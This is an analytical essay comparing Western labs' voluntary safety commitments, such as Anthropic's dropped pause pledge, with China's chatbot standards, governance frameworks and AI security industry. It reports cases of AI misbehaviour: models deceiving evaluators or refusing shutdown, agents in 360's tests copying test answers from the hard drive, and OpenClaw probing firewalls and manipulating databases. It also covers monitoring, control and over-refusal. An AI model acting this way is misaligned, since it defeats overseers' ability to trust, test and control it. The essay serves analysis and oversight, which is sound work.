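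The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared for AI as capable as people. Its head, Miles Brundage, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving and that OpenAI was splitting the team up among other departments. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready.

A month earlier Altman had named Joshua Achiam head of Mission Alignment. The team's job was to explain OpenAI's mission to employees and the public, which is closer to the office sense of duiqi than to research on how models behave. Despite its name, it was not a successor to Superalignment. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team, which had a handful of members, and made Achiam its chief futurist. The company called the change a routine reorganisation.

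Outsiders could easily see that both teams had existed and then closed. They had much more difficulty telling whether either team had changed a decision, because OpenAI had not published a budget for either one or publicly given either the power to delay a launch. The closures are therefore weaker evidence of a broken promise than the Superalignment case.

Grants are easier to check than the use of chips inside a company, because the recipients can confirm them. In December 2023 OpenAI, together with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, announced $10 million in grants for outside research on superalignment. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured, and its non-profit parent became the OpenAI Foundation, with a stake in the business worth about $130 billion. The foundation pledged a combined $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", meaning technical protection against risks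 from AI.

The foundation did not set a deadline or say how it would divide the money between the two causes. It could spend $24 billion on medicine and $1 billion on AI resilience over thirty years and still meet its commitment. American non-profits have to list their grants in tax filings, so outsiders should eventually be able to add up what it spent, though they would have to decide which grants count as AI safety.

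By April 2026 Altman sounded less attached to the subject. In a New Yorker interview summarised by Tech Brew, he said that his "vibes" didn't fit much of traditional AI safety. He added that OpenAI would keep running safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects", which is so vague a promise that it would be very hard to break.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic promised to stop work under certain conditions rather than set aside a share of its resources. Anthropic (2023) put the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able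 to copy itself and operate alone.

Each level came with safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to make its security good enough that criminal groups would be unlikely to steal the weights. It could deploy the model only after experts had tried and failed to get dangerous help from it. If tests showed that a model was close to the next level and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training until they were.

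Anthropic also designed the policy to give warning before a model became dangerous. The company would test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. The tests were supposed to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would be dangerous. If a model became dangerous at 600 units, for example, the tests would trigger at 100. A model that passed at 99 would face its next test at 396, still below 600.

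This arithmetic works only if the margin is sixfold. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the margin, and that current techniques could not predict it with confidence. The company had also finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic methods for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the added risk to be minimal. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these lapses, but the disclosures also show how much outsiders depended on the company to report them.

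People disagree about how firm the promise to pause was. In one passage the policy said that following the ASL scheme "implies that we commit to pause", and in another it said, "We commit to pause training". It allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to cover a competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

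Anthropic more quietly dropped another 2023 promise, to define its tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. It recorded the change in a marked-up copy of the policy but not in the main version history, so readers could have found it by comparing the documents, though few would have done so. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it had some higher capability thresholds in place but not the detailed warning tests it had originally promised.

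### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Version 3.0 of the policy, effective from 24 February 2026, no longer committed Anthropic to pausing. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests had not clearly shown whether models had crossed the thresholds. Claude now passed most of the quick biology tests, but this did not prove that it could help someone make a weapon. Second, governments had done less about AI safety than the company had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards needed at higher levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to put in place.

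Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic had therefore given up the promise before competition forced it to choose between pausing and breaking its word.

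The competition argument is reasonable, but competition was not new in 2026. A footnote in the 2023 policy had addressed part of the argument, and said that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." By 2026 the question had expanded from how dangerous Anthropic's own model would be to include how much danger it would add to a world that already had its competitors' models.

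In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund found the change easier to defend than they had expected. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, and they preferred an honest statement to a promise the company would not keep. Under the old rules, Anthropic also had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They noted that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place.

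Their objections were serious, though. A pause would have shown the public and governments that Anthropic believed its own warnings. A report that admitted high risk but defended a release would attract much less attention. Other companies might copy the weaker promise without adding the new reporting. And if only regulation could solve the competition problem, they argued, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for it. According to Semafor, a board member had defended the new version as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", but the old promise had been credible because it bound the company.

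Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a list of nonbinding safety goals, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and a Risk Report published every three to six months. In April 2026 it announced that it had met two of the goals by starting ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Outsiders could not verify either claim. Williams and Freund suggested firmer commitments that would be easier to audit, such as a minimum staff or budget for the goals.

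Parts of the Risk Reports are easier to check. Anyone can see whether a report appears on time and whether Anthropic admits to a gap between its safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. The test results and most of the judgements still come from the company. Version 3.0 required an outside review only when Anthropic had heavily redacted the report on a very capable model. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, has also been able to request a review.

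Anthropic's original promise to pause had the same weakness. Outsiders could read the rule, but the company ran the tests and decided whether a model had reached the threshold for pausing. Outsiders would probably have noticed a long delay to a release, but not a training run that continued when it should have stopped.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's leaders talked about teams and procedures rather than a share of computing power. In February 2024 the company created an AI Safety and Alignment organisation under Anca Dragan, a robotics researcher from the University of California, Berkeley. It published its Frontier Safety Framework in May, eight months after Anthropic's policy. The framework defined "critical capability levels" in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. The company aimed to test its models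 after every sixfold increase in effective compute, compared with Anthropic's fourfold.

DeepMind had promised less, so it had less to withdraw. It was also more open early on about how much depended on its competitors. In its February 2025 revision, DeepMind warned that some protections lose much of their value if only one company uses them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Anthropic moved to a similar position a year later. By then, Semafor reported, the chief executives of both companies had suggested that no single developer could slow down without help from regulators.

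Outsiders could check little about DeepMind's internal tests, but they could compare a model's release date with that of its safety documentation. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the first model card, a short document on the model's testing and limits, about three weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a transparency pledge it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google had called the March version experimental, although the public could already use it, and said it was keeping its commitments.

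## 2023–2026: Chinese state documents supply companies' safety language

A Chinese company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public has to run tests set out in documents from the government and its standards committee, TC260. The company's staff often use phrases from these documents when they talk about safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, by contrast, wrote their own safety promises and could rewrite them.

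| Date | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services | Regulation |
| February 2024 | TC260-003, basic safety requirements for those services | Technical document for companies registering a service |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | Guidance |
| April 2025 | GB/T 45654-2025, successor to TC260-003 | National standard, in effect since November 2025 |
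| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Guidance |
| April 2026 | Measures on AI ethics review | Government measures that require ethics committees |
| September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance |

### Rules for public chatbots

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures on 10 July 2023. Article 17 calls for a safety assessment. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, TC260-003 gave companies a clear standard for carrying it out.

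TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024) required companies to assess their services when registering them and to submit a report. A company that built its service on someone else's foundation model had to choose one that was already registered. It could not, for example, put a Chinese interface on an American model that was not registered in China.

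The national standard keeps most of TC260-003's thresholds, but CSET's translations of the two texts show that it drops a clause instructing companies to assess whether their supply of chips and software was secure and stable. That clause was close to the oldest meaning of "safe and controllable". The translations also show that the national standard lets each company decide how many illegal or "unhealthy" messages a user can send before being suspended, whereas TC260-003 set a fixed limit.

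GB/T marks a recommended standard rather than a mandatory one, according to the website Tech Jacks Solutions. A company would still find the standard hard to ignore, because regulators can use it when they register and test services.

### What a company does before launch

Under the national standard, a company preparing a public chatbot has to do roughly the following:

1. **Check the sources of its training data.** The company samples each website, supplier or open dataset before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy, the company can't use that source. It repeats the check on what it has collected.
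2. **Filter the data and sample the result.** People check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of the data, with a pass mark of 98%.
3. **Build a keyword list.** The list needs at least 10,000 terms, and the company updates it at least once a week.
4. **Write test questions.** The company needs at least 2,000, covering all 31 risks in the standard, and updates them at least monthly.
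5. **Write refusal questions.** One set of at least 500 contains questions the chatbot should refuse. Another set of at least 500 contains questions it should answer.
6. **Run the tests and report the results.** TC260-003 also requires signatures from the company's legal representative and the people responsible for the safety assessment and the legal review. The legal representative can sign in two of these roles.

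The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight concern "core socialist values", and they include subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and useless answers in services such as medical advice.

Companies have a lot of freedom in choosing the keywords and questions. The standard sets minimums of 200 keywords for each of the eight risks related to socialist values and 100 for each form of discrimination. These add up to 2,500, so a company with the minimum list of 10,000 can choose where to use the other 7,500. The minimums for test questions add up to 1,130 across all the risks, so a company with 2,000 questions can divide the remaining 870 as it likes.

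The questions a chatbot should answer include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot that declines every political question would fail. TC260-003 also tells companies to guide their models towards "positive" content. This may help explain the answers about Uyghur culture that Colville got from the Zhipu and DeepSeek models.

TC260-003 lets a company do the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor. A company can therefore write the questions, judge the answers and report its own score. American companies' tests have a similar weakness, but in China the regulator receives the report and can compare it with published thresholds.

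### A worked example

Suppose a company tests its chatbot with the smallest samples allowed and gets these results:

| Test | Sample | Needed to pass | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 900 | 930 | Pass |
| Acceptable answers, judged by software | 1,000 | At least 900 | 921 | Pass |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 285 | 291 | Pass |
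| Refusals of questions it should answer | 300 | No more than 15 | 18 | Fail |

The chatbot fails this part of the assessment because it refused 6% of the questions it should have answered, and the limit is 5%. To pass, the company could retrain it to answer at least three more of them. The retrained chatbot might also answer some questions it should refuse, but it could answer six more of those and still pass with 285 refusals. A chatbot that refused every question would fail the fourth test completely, despite a perfect score on the third.

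Under TC260-003, missing a requirement does not necessarily end a company's application. The company explains why it missed the requirement and how it plans to meet it. The report then concludes that the service partially meets the requirements, and the regulator decides what to do.

The pass marks apply to all the risks together, so a chatbot can pass while failing badly on one. The standard requires only 50 questions about separatism. If the bank has 2,000 questions, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of these. A chatbot that answered all 25 unacceptably and everything else acceptably would score 97.5%, far above the pass mark.

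The refusal test might not catch the problem either. With the minimum of 20 separatism questions in a bank of 500, a sample of 300 would contain about 12. If the chatbot answered all 12 and correctly refused the other 288, it would pass with 96%. A regulator would probably object to a chatbot that failed every separatism question, even if its totals met the published thresholds.

### Risks that the rules test and risks that they only mention

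The assessment covers political content in much more detail than dangerous capabilities.

| Risk | What the rules ask for |
|---|---|
| Violations of socialist values; discrimination | At least 50 test questions, 20 refusal questions and 100 or 200 keywords for each of 17 risks |
| Commercial violations, violations of people's rights and unreliable answers | At least 20 test questions for each of 14 risks |
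| Software vulnerabilities and backdoors | Regular checks and records of them, but no pass mark |
| Malware, biological weapons and chemical weapons | A mention in TC260-003 |
| Deception, self-replication and self-modification | A mention in TC260-003 |

The assessor judges a company's work on backdoors by reading its plans and records, and does not search the model for backdoors. In September 2026 Wang Zhiwei, a division head at CAC's data and technology centre, said that China still lacked routine professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. His comments appear in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by 央广网, China National Radio's website.

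The last two rows come from one sentence in TC260-003 that Wasil and Durgin quoted in part. TC260-003 sets no test for any of these risks. The national standard omits the sentence, so a company can now complete the assessment without considering whether its model might deceive its testers.

Some content tests could still overlap with frontier risk. For example, a question about making a nerve agent might fall under terrorism or other illegal content, and a good chatbot would refuse to answer it. But a refusal doesn't show how much the model could help someone who had removed its safeguards, which matters particularly for open-weight models.

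Another state body, the research institute CAICT, has begun to plan tests for these risks. On 10 February 2026 it released a new version of its AI anquan benchmark with a section on deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, called it the most comprehensive overhaul of the benchmark. However, the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks, and the newsletter described it as unclear when CAICT would test the rest and publish the results. CAICT's practice has also been to publish results without naming the models, which makes it difficult for outsiders to compare the results with a particular executive's claims.

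### Loss of control in the three frameworks

Frontier risk disappeared from the chatbot standard but became more prominent in TC260's governance frameworks, which are guidance for a much wider group, including researchers, officials and users.

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) on 9 September 2024 to put Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster CCTV that version 1.0 concentrated on risks within AI systems and in their use (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Concordia AI noted at the time in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that the framework was the country's first and gave frontier risks "substantial treatment".

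Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. It added principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Carnegie Endowment (2025) highlighted the framework's warning that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. DeepSeek and Alibaba had become well known for releasing open-source models. Carnegie's analysts considered the warning significant but found the proposed remedy unsatisfying because it only called for stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from open-source and foundation models.

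TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, is more direct about loss of control. In the preface, TC260 describes AI systems that have begun to improve themselves and warns that the speed and direction of progress could escape human prediction and control. One of the framework's five principles covers trustworthy use and "preventing loss of control". The document also includes a separate risk management framework for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence), which takes up nine of the Chinese version's 48 pages.

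OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, compares the rules for agents to personnel management. An organisation gives each agent an identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person approves high-risk actions. When the organisation retires an agent, it cancels the agent's credentials and shuts down any remaining processes. Version 3.0 also discusses cases of models that deceived their evaluators or refused instructions to shut down. These cases are much closer to what Anthropic and OpenAI call alignment problems than anything in the chatbot standard.

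But the framework is not mainly about frontier risk. According to the commentary, it also covers threats to the state's ideology, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity. Even foreign export controls that disrupt supply chains count as an inherent AI safety risk. TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) in the opening sentence of its principles. A company could therefore quote the framework accurately while talking about loss of control, censorship, chip supplies or faster product development.

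Other state bodies also addressed loss of control in 2026. In May, CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on agents that listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems.

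Not all officials and state researchers treated the problem as urgent. Before version 3.0 came out, AI Safety in China summarised a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control over artificial general intelligence medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. TC260's priorities for new standards, published in April 2026, included agents and safety guardrails but not biological weapons or deception, although the head of its new AI safety group had called for work on frontier risks.

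The law doesn't require companies to follow the framework. Wen called it a yardstick regulators could use to judge companies, and said following it could also win customers' trust. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* made a similar point about version 2.0. CAC had become slower to issue binding rules after regulating generative AI, but it kept its influence through TC260's annual updates.

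### Official phrases in company statements

Some Chinese companies' language about safety closely matches these documents. The shared phrases are in bold.

| Official wording | Company wording |
|---|---|
| Framework 1.0 sets out a "**full-lifecycle**" system of governance | An Alibaba specialist calls for safety mechanisms throughout a project's **full life cycle** (全生命周期) |
| TC260's draft guide to the agent software OpenClaw covers the deployment security **lifecycle** | Ant Group and Tsinghua University publish a five-layer **lifecycle** security framework for the same software |
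| 人工智能**安全**治理框架 (AI **Safety** Governance Framework), September 2024 | 人工智能**安全**承诺 (AI **Safety** Commitments), signed by seventeen companies in December 2024 |

The Alibaba specialist, Yang Xiaofang, spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026). She argued that companies now had to manage agents whose behaviour kept changing, so they should analyse that behaviour and move from passive control to active engineering. Her reference to the full life cycle fits the official language SESEC describes in its summary of version 1.0. Her call to analyse behaviour is a more specific view of how to manage agents.

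"Life cycle" is also an ordinary engineering term, so its appearance in both places is weak evidence of borrowing. The title of the December 2024 pledge, which the companies signed three months after version 1.0 came out, is not much stronger evidence because "AI safety" is the normal name for the subject. The similarities do show that a company can describe its safety work in terms regulators already use without explaining which risks it has in mind.

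Some phrases in companies' statements that look like official language may have originally come from company engineers, since companies helped to draft the standards. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group and Zhipu all helped to draft TC260-003. Zhipu was not on the list of drafters for the national standard, but DeepSeek had been added. ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot AI were on neither list.

Companies can also make pledges before a rule exists. In early February 2026, thirteen Chinese companies signed agent safety commitments in an initiative led by the AI Industry Alliance, three months before the government's policy on agents. The signatories may have wanted to prevent harm, prepare for a rule they expected, or influence what the rule required. The shared vocabulary does not distinguish between these motives.

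### Compliance and conviction

Chinese companies may repeat official language because they have to please regulators, not because they worry about what their models might do. CSET's analysts support part of this interpretation in *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025). They trace the standards to leaders' concerns about content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, and they doubt how far companies will follow the standards while rushing to develop new models.

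Readers can't infer from the wording alone that executives lack conviction. An executive who worries about loss of control has the same reason to use official phrases as one who doesn't, since a regulator may judge both their companies against the same framework. Ethics committees present the same problem, because the government's measures of April 2026 require them and a company that sets one up may only be obeying the rules.

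The other reading is that China's rules deserve more credit than American companies' promises because they are binding. A company launching a public chatbot in China has to assess it, and the regulator can compare the results with published thresholds. The United States has no uniform federal rules of this kind. According to the OhmyNews commentary, state laws such as California's and companies' own policies fill the gap. A Chinese company can't exempt itself from the Interim Measures the way an American company can withdraw a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

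This argument is valid but limited. China's tests cover problems such as discrimination and privacy as well as political content, but CSET's translators question how enforceable the national standard's stricter measures are in such a competitive industry. TC260-003 also applies only to services for the public within China, not to published weights or to models that a company uses only internally.

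The Chinese tests are also a poor measure of frontier risk. Neither the chatbot standard nor American federal law requires a company to test before launch whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon or could deceive its developers. To learn about these risks, outsiders still depend on voluntary testing in both countries.

China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Outlook India that it would be the first of its kind in the world. Companies would be legally required to measure a form of loss of control if the standard includes a test of whether an agent can escape its restrictions or resist being shut down. If it requires only plans and records, as the current standard does for backdoors, a company could comply without testing whether it can control its agents.

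## AI safety as a commercial security product in China

A Chinese company that wants to launch a chatbot can pay another company to help prepare the keyword lists, test questions and safety report. It may also want protection against hackers, data leaks and mistakes by its own AI agents. Cybersecurity companies and specialist start-ups sell both services as AI anquan. These companies make money from safety, so their executives have a reason to talk about it even if they aren't worried.

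### What the sellers offer

| Product or service | What it does | Main reason to buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Checks a user's message before the model receives it | Illegal content; attempts to manipulate the model |
| Output filter | Checks the model's answer before the user sees it | Illegal content; leaks |
| Guard model | Judges messages and answers by their meaning, using a second AI model | The same, where keyword filters miss too much |
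| Red-team testing | Attacks the customer's model and reports the failures | Registration; fear of a public failure |
| Filing assistance | Prepares question banks, keyword lists and the report for the regulator | Registration |
| Agent monitoring | Records an agent's actions, limits its permissions and can stop it | Leaks; damage to the customer's systems |

In October 2023 the Beijing cybersecurity company 360 announced a security package for large AI models. According to Sina Technology's *Zhou Hongli revealed 360 model security solutions*, it included a content guardrail, data monitoring and a small specialised model that supervised the large model's output.

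Guard models miss some harmful requests and block some acceptable ones. Suppose a bank's chatbot receives 100,000 messages a day, and 100 of them ask for something it must refuse. A guard model that catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop 99 bad messages and 999 acceptable ones. The seller could truthfully advertise a 99% success rate, even though about nine in ten of the blocked messages were acceptable.

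By November 2025, 360 was selling two kinds of protection, as 古 (2025) reported from the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. One was an external guard that customers could add to an existing model. The other was part of 360's own software for storing company documents and running agents, so customers had to use that software to get it.

### Who buys them

For public chatbots, the registration tests create much of the demand. A company that uses a model only internally doesn't have to take them, but it may worry about leaks and disruption. Zhou Hongyi, 360's founder, gave two examples in Global Times' *‘Using AI to secure AI’ in large language model applications* (2025). A model trained on confidential documents might disclose them to someone unauthorized to read them, and a hijacked agent might send harmful emails or halt a production line. According to 古's *2025上合组织论坛* (2025), 360 said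 in May 2025 that government, energy, finance and education customers were using its security model.

Officials have given these customers more reasons to worry. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six AI risks in a magazine article summarised in HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. He put threats to political security first, cyberattacks second and leaks third, including leaks by Chinese users who enter sensitive information into foreign AI products. In September 2026 the internet regulator's Wang Lihong warned that agents with broad access to a computer could become "covert accomplices" of attackers, Global Times reported. After warnings like these, a manager at a state bank might find it easier to justify buying protection than not buying it.

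Certificates may also help a company win customers. CAICT invites companies to register for its tests, then issues certificates and publicises the results. ChinAI reports that in one earlier test, attacks caused a 200% rise in harmful output from a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025. CAICT did not name the model, which helps companies that sell tests, because a business would have needed another test to find out whether its own supplier had this problem.

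The law creates much less demand for tests of frontier risk. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law, has explained that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and quick reports to the government.

### Zhou Hongyi's account of AI safety

Zhou has discussed loss of control of AI since at least 2023. His company sells AI as well as products that protect against it. He can promote policy proposals as a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body.

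In June 2023 he used "safe and controllable" to mean human control. The Hong Kong news agency 經濟通 reported him as saying that a model should remain a "co-pilot", with human will playing the key role in decisions. That October he divided the risks into three stages. The most urgent were cybersecurity, data security and the content of a model's answers. Next came malicious uses, such as fraud with imitated faces and voices. The long-term risk was that more powerful AI could threaten human survival. 360's product dealt mainly with the first stage.

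Once agents became common, Zhou started to describe loss of control as a present problem. In TMTPost's interview *周鸿祎谈AI* (14 October 2026), he called it certain and said only the amount of harm was in doubt. He argued that an agent needs a goal to be useful, that training rewards it for reaching that goal, and that when the goal is strong enough, the agent may ignore the moral rules its developers added later. He compared those rules to the political education classes that Chinese students take.

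Zhou offered some evidence from 360's own tests. An agent that found the answers to a test elsewhere on the hard drive would use them rather than do the work. The agent software OpenClaw probed firewalls and tried to manipulate databases when 360 let it into an internal network. These are alignment failures in the American sense, and Zhou said they happened because the agents were pursuing a goal, not because they wished to cause harm. He didn't expect loss of control to have very severe consequences yet.

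Zhou's remedy is to use AI to police AI (以模治模). Guard systems watch a company's agents, and people can stop an agent or shut down the isolated environment it runs in. In September 2026 he called for controls that let people audit, intervene in and block an agent's actions, according to Yicai. This approach assumes that training won't make agents fully reliable, so a customer needs protection whichever model it buys. It also suits 360, which does not plan to compete on large foundation models. Zhou told TMTPost that the company would focus on agent platforms and AI security.

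In the same interview, Zhou harshly criticized American labs. He said companies were now embarrassed to claim they had reached artificial general intelligence unless their model had escaped control or hacked something. In his view, the labs exaggerated real problems to advertise their models and to encourage regulation that would hold back competitors, including Chinese open-source developers. He disagreed with people in China who, he said, saw AI safety as simply an American trick.

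Zhou Hongyi's policy proposals are each defensible, but together they would help his company, 360, sell security products while lowering the risk of penalties for its own AI products. In March 2024 he planned to propose that the state regulate AI security, according to 360's *《中国日报》等刊发全国政协委员周鸿祎两会采访*. A year later he asked for policies to support leading companies that offered "security plus AI". He also wanted regulators to tolerate minor errors such as hallucinations, in which models present false statements as fact.

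### From guarding models to finding software flaws

360's most prominent security products in 2026 were two cybersecurity tools rather than filters: Tulongfeng, which searches software for vulnerabilities, and Yitianzhen, which automates defence against attacks. Zhou presented them in June. According to Quartz (2026), he described them as an answer to Anthropic's Claude Mythos and said such a weapon "cannot be held only by others".

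Zhou said at the launch that Tulongfeng had found 3,432 vulnerabilities, according to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*. By October, 360 was claiming more than 10,000, including old flaws in Windows and Office and flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents. The totals don't show how many of the flaws were serious or how many the software's makers had confirmed.

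The Gartner analysts Chen, Zhao and Yu (2026) wrote that 360 had opened Tulongfeng only to an elite group of domestic partners, which left other companies in China facing "dual exclusion". As with Mythos, the restriction kept a dangerous tool from many defenders as well as many possible attackers.

### Other Chinese sellers

Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi An Xin, connects AI safety with export sales. In *AI development needs both speed and safety*, a comment piece for Global Times, he cites a recent OpenAI "jailbreak" incident as a warning. He argues that Chinese AI companies need to prevent leaks, secure their models and obey foreign data rules if they want overseas customers to trust them. He adds that Qi An Xin has helped a group of Chinese companies expand abroad.

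Fangcun AI, a company that sells AI safety expertise, tested a DeepSeek model in 2026. Its chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, told Global Times that an agent can cause harm at any point while carrying out a task, so developers can't rely only on alignment during training and also need outside monitoring while models run. Its chief executive, Li Xiaojian, said that demand for independent testers would grow as more developers entered the market. Both arguments are plausible, and Fangcun would gain business if developers accepted them.

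### DeepSeek-R1-Safe

In September 2025 Huawei announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it modified with Zhejiang University. DeepSeek had no apparent role in the project. Huawei used 1,000 of its Ascend AI chips to train the model, according to The Standard's *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring*.

Zhejiang University and Huawei's *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架* outlines how the developers trained and tested the model. They first built a set of training examples in Chinese and English, guided by Chinese and foreign laws and "core values". The examples included reasoning about safety as well as safe answers. The developers then trained R1 under safety constraints, applied reinforcement learning with human feedback (a form of preference training), and tested the result for safety and general ability.

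| Huawei's measure | Huawei's result |
|---|---|
| Common harmful requests | Nearly 100% blocked |
| Disguised requests | About 40% blocked |
| Overall "security defence" score | 83% |
| General performance, compared with the original R1 | Less than 1% lower |

"Safe" here mostly meant content security. The harms Huawei named were toxic speech, politically sensitive content and incitement to illegal activities. *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) counts 14 common threats. None of the four figures measures whether the model would deceive its developers or resist being shut down.

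The overall score is hard to interpret without knowing how Huawei combined its tests. If it was a weighted average of the first two results, the ordinary requests made up about 72% of it (0.72 × 100 + 0.28 × 40 ≈ 83). With equal weights, the model would have scored about 70%.

Huawei also said the model beat others, including Alibaba's Qwen-235B and the original R1, by 8% to 15%. If it meant percentage points, the other models scored between 68% and 75%, so they blocked most of what Huawei tested. The extra training made a useful difference on Huawei's measure, but buyers might expect a larger one from the name "Safe".

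The small loss of performance is encouraging, but it doesn't fully show how useful the model is. Jackson reports that the comparison covered knowledge, mathematical reasoning and generating counterfactual text. A model could do well on all three and still refuse many acceptable questions about politics, a fault that China's registration tests are meant to catch.

Huawei and the university published the model's weights, so Huawei was not charging for the model itself. Huawei can still profit from the hardware, because running the model requires at least eight of its Atlas 800T A2 servers. A state-owned customer could get filtered answers and Chinese hardware together, which covers two of the meanings of "safe and controllable".

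### What is specific to China

American companies sell many of the same security products. Microsoft's security team has compared AI agents to insider threats, meaning people who misuse access that an organisation has given them. The team recommends minimal permissions, human review and records of what agents do, according to Yesky, a Chinese technology site.

American sellers also publish alarming test results. Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security, wrote the Cloud Security Alliance report *DeepSeek-R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content* (2025) a month after R1 came out. Enkrypt described the findings as a dark turn in the race between the United States and China. The report gave businesses a reason to worry about DeepSeek and to consider buying products like Enkrypt's.

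The main difference is that Chinese customers must keep politically forbidden content out of a public chatbot before they can register it. American customers have no equivalent federal duty, so American sellers depend more on customers' fear of leaks, lawsuits and bad publicity.

Americans also argue about guardrails that block too much security work. In July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face turned to Chinese open-source AI during a cyberattack because the guardrails on American models had hampered its defence, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump, cited the case to argue against restricting American models on tasks that Chinese models handled without difficulty.

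### Marketing or real testing

Zhou accuses American labs of exaggerating danger for commercial reasons, and readers can fairly ask whether he does the same. A security company benefits when customers think a risk is high, whether or not it is, so a general warning from its founder is weak evidence of danger. Zhou also tends to issue warnings when 360 has a related product to sell. The company was offering AI-based security when he called traditional security inadequate against AI-enhanced threats (Ma 2024, *360 Group invest in cybersecurity large models*), and again in June 2026, when he predicted that AI model makers would "mercilessly" wipe out traditional security companies (TMTPost, *周鸿祎一小时密集输出*).

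Customers pay AI security companies for testing as well as warnings, and a seller can lose business if its product fails. If a filter lets through a chatbot answer that gets the customer into trouble with regulators, the customer will know. When 360 reports a software vulnerability, the software's maker can confirm or reject it. Specific claims about filters and software flaws are therefore more credible than predictions about AI in general.

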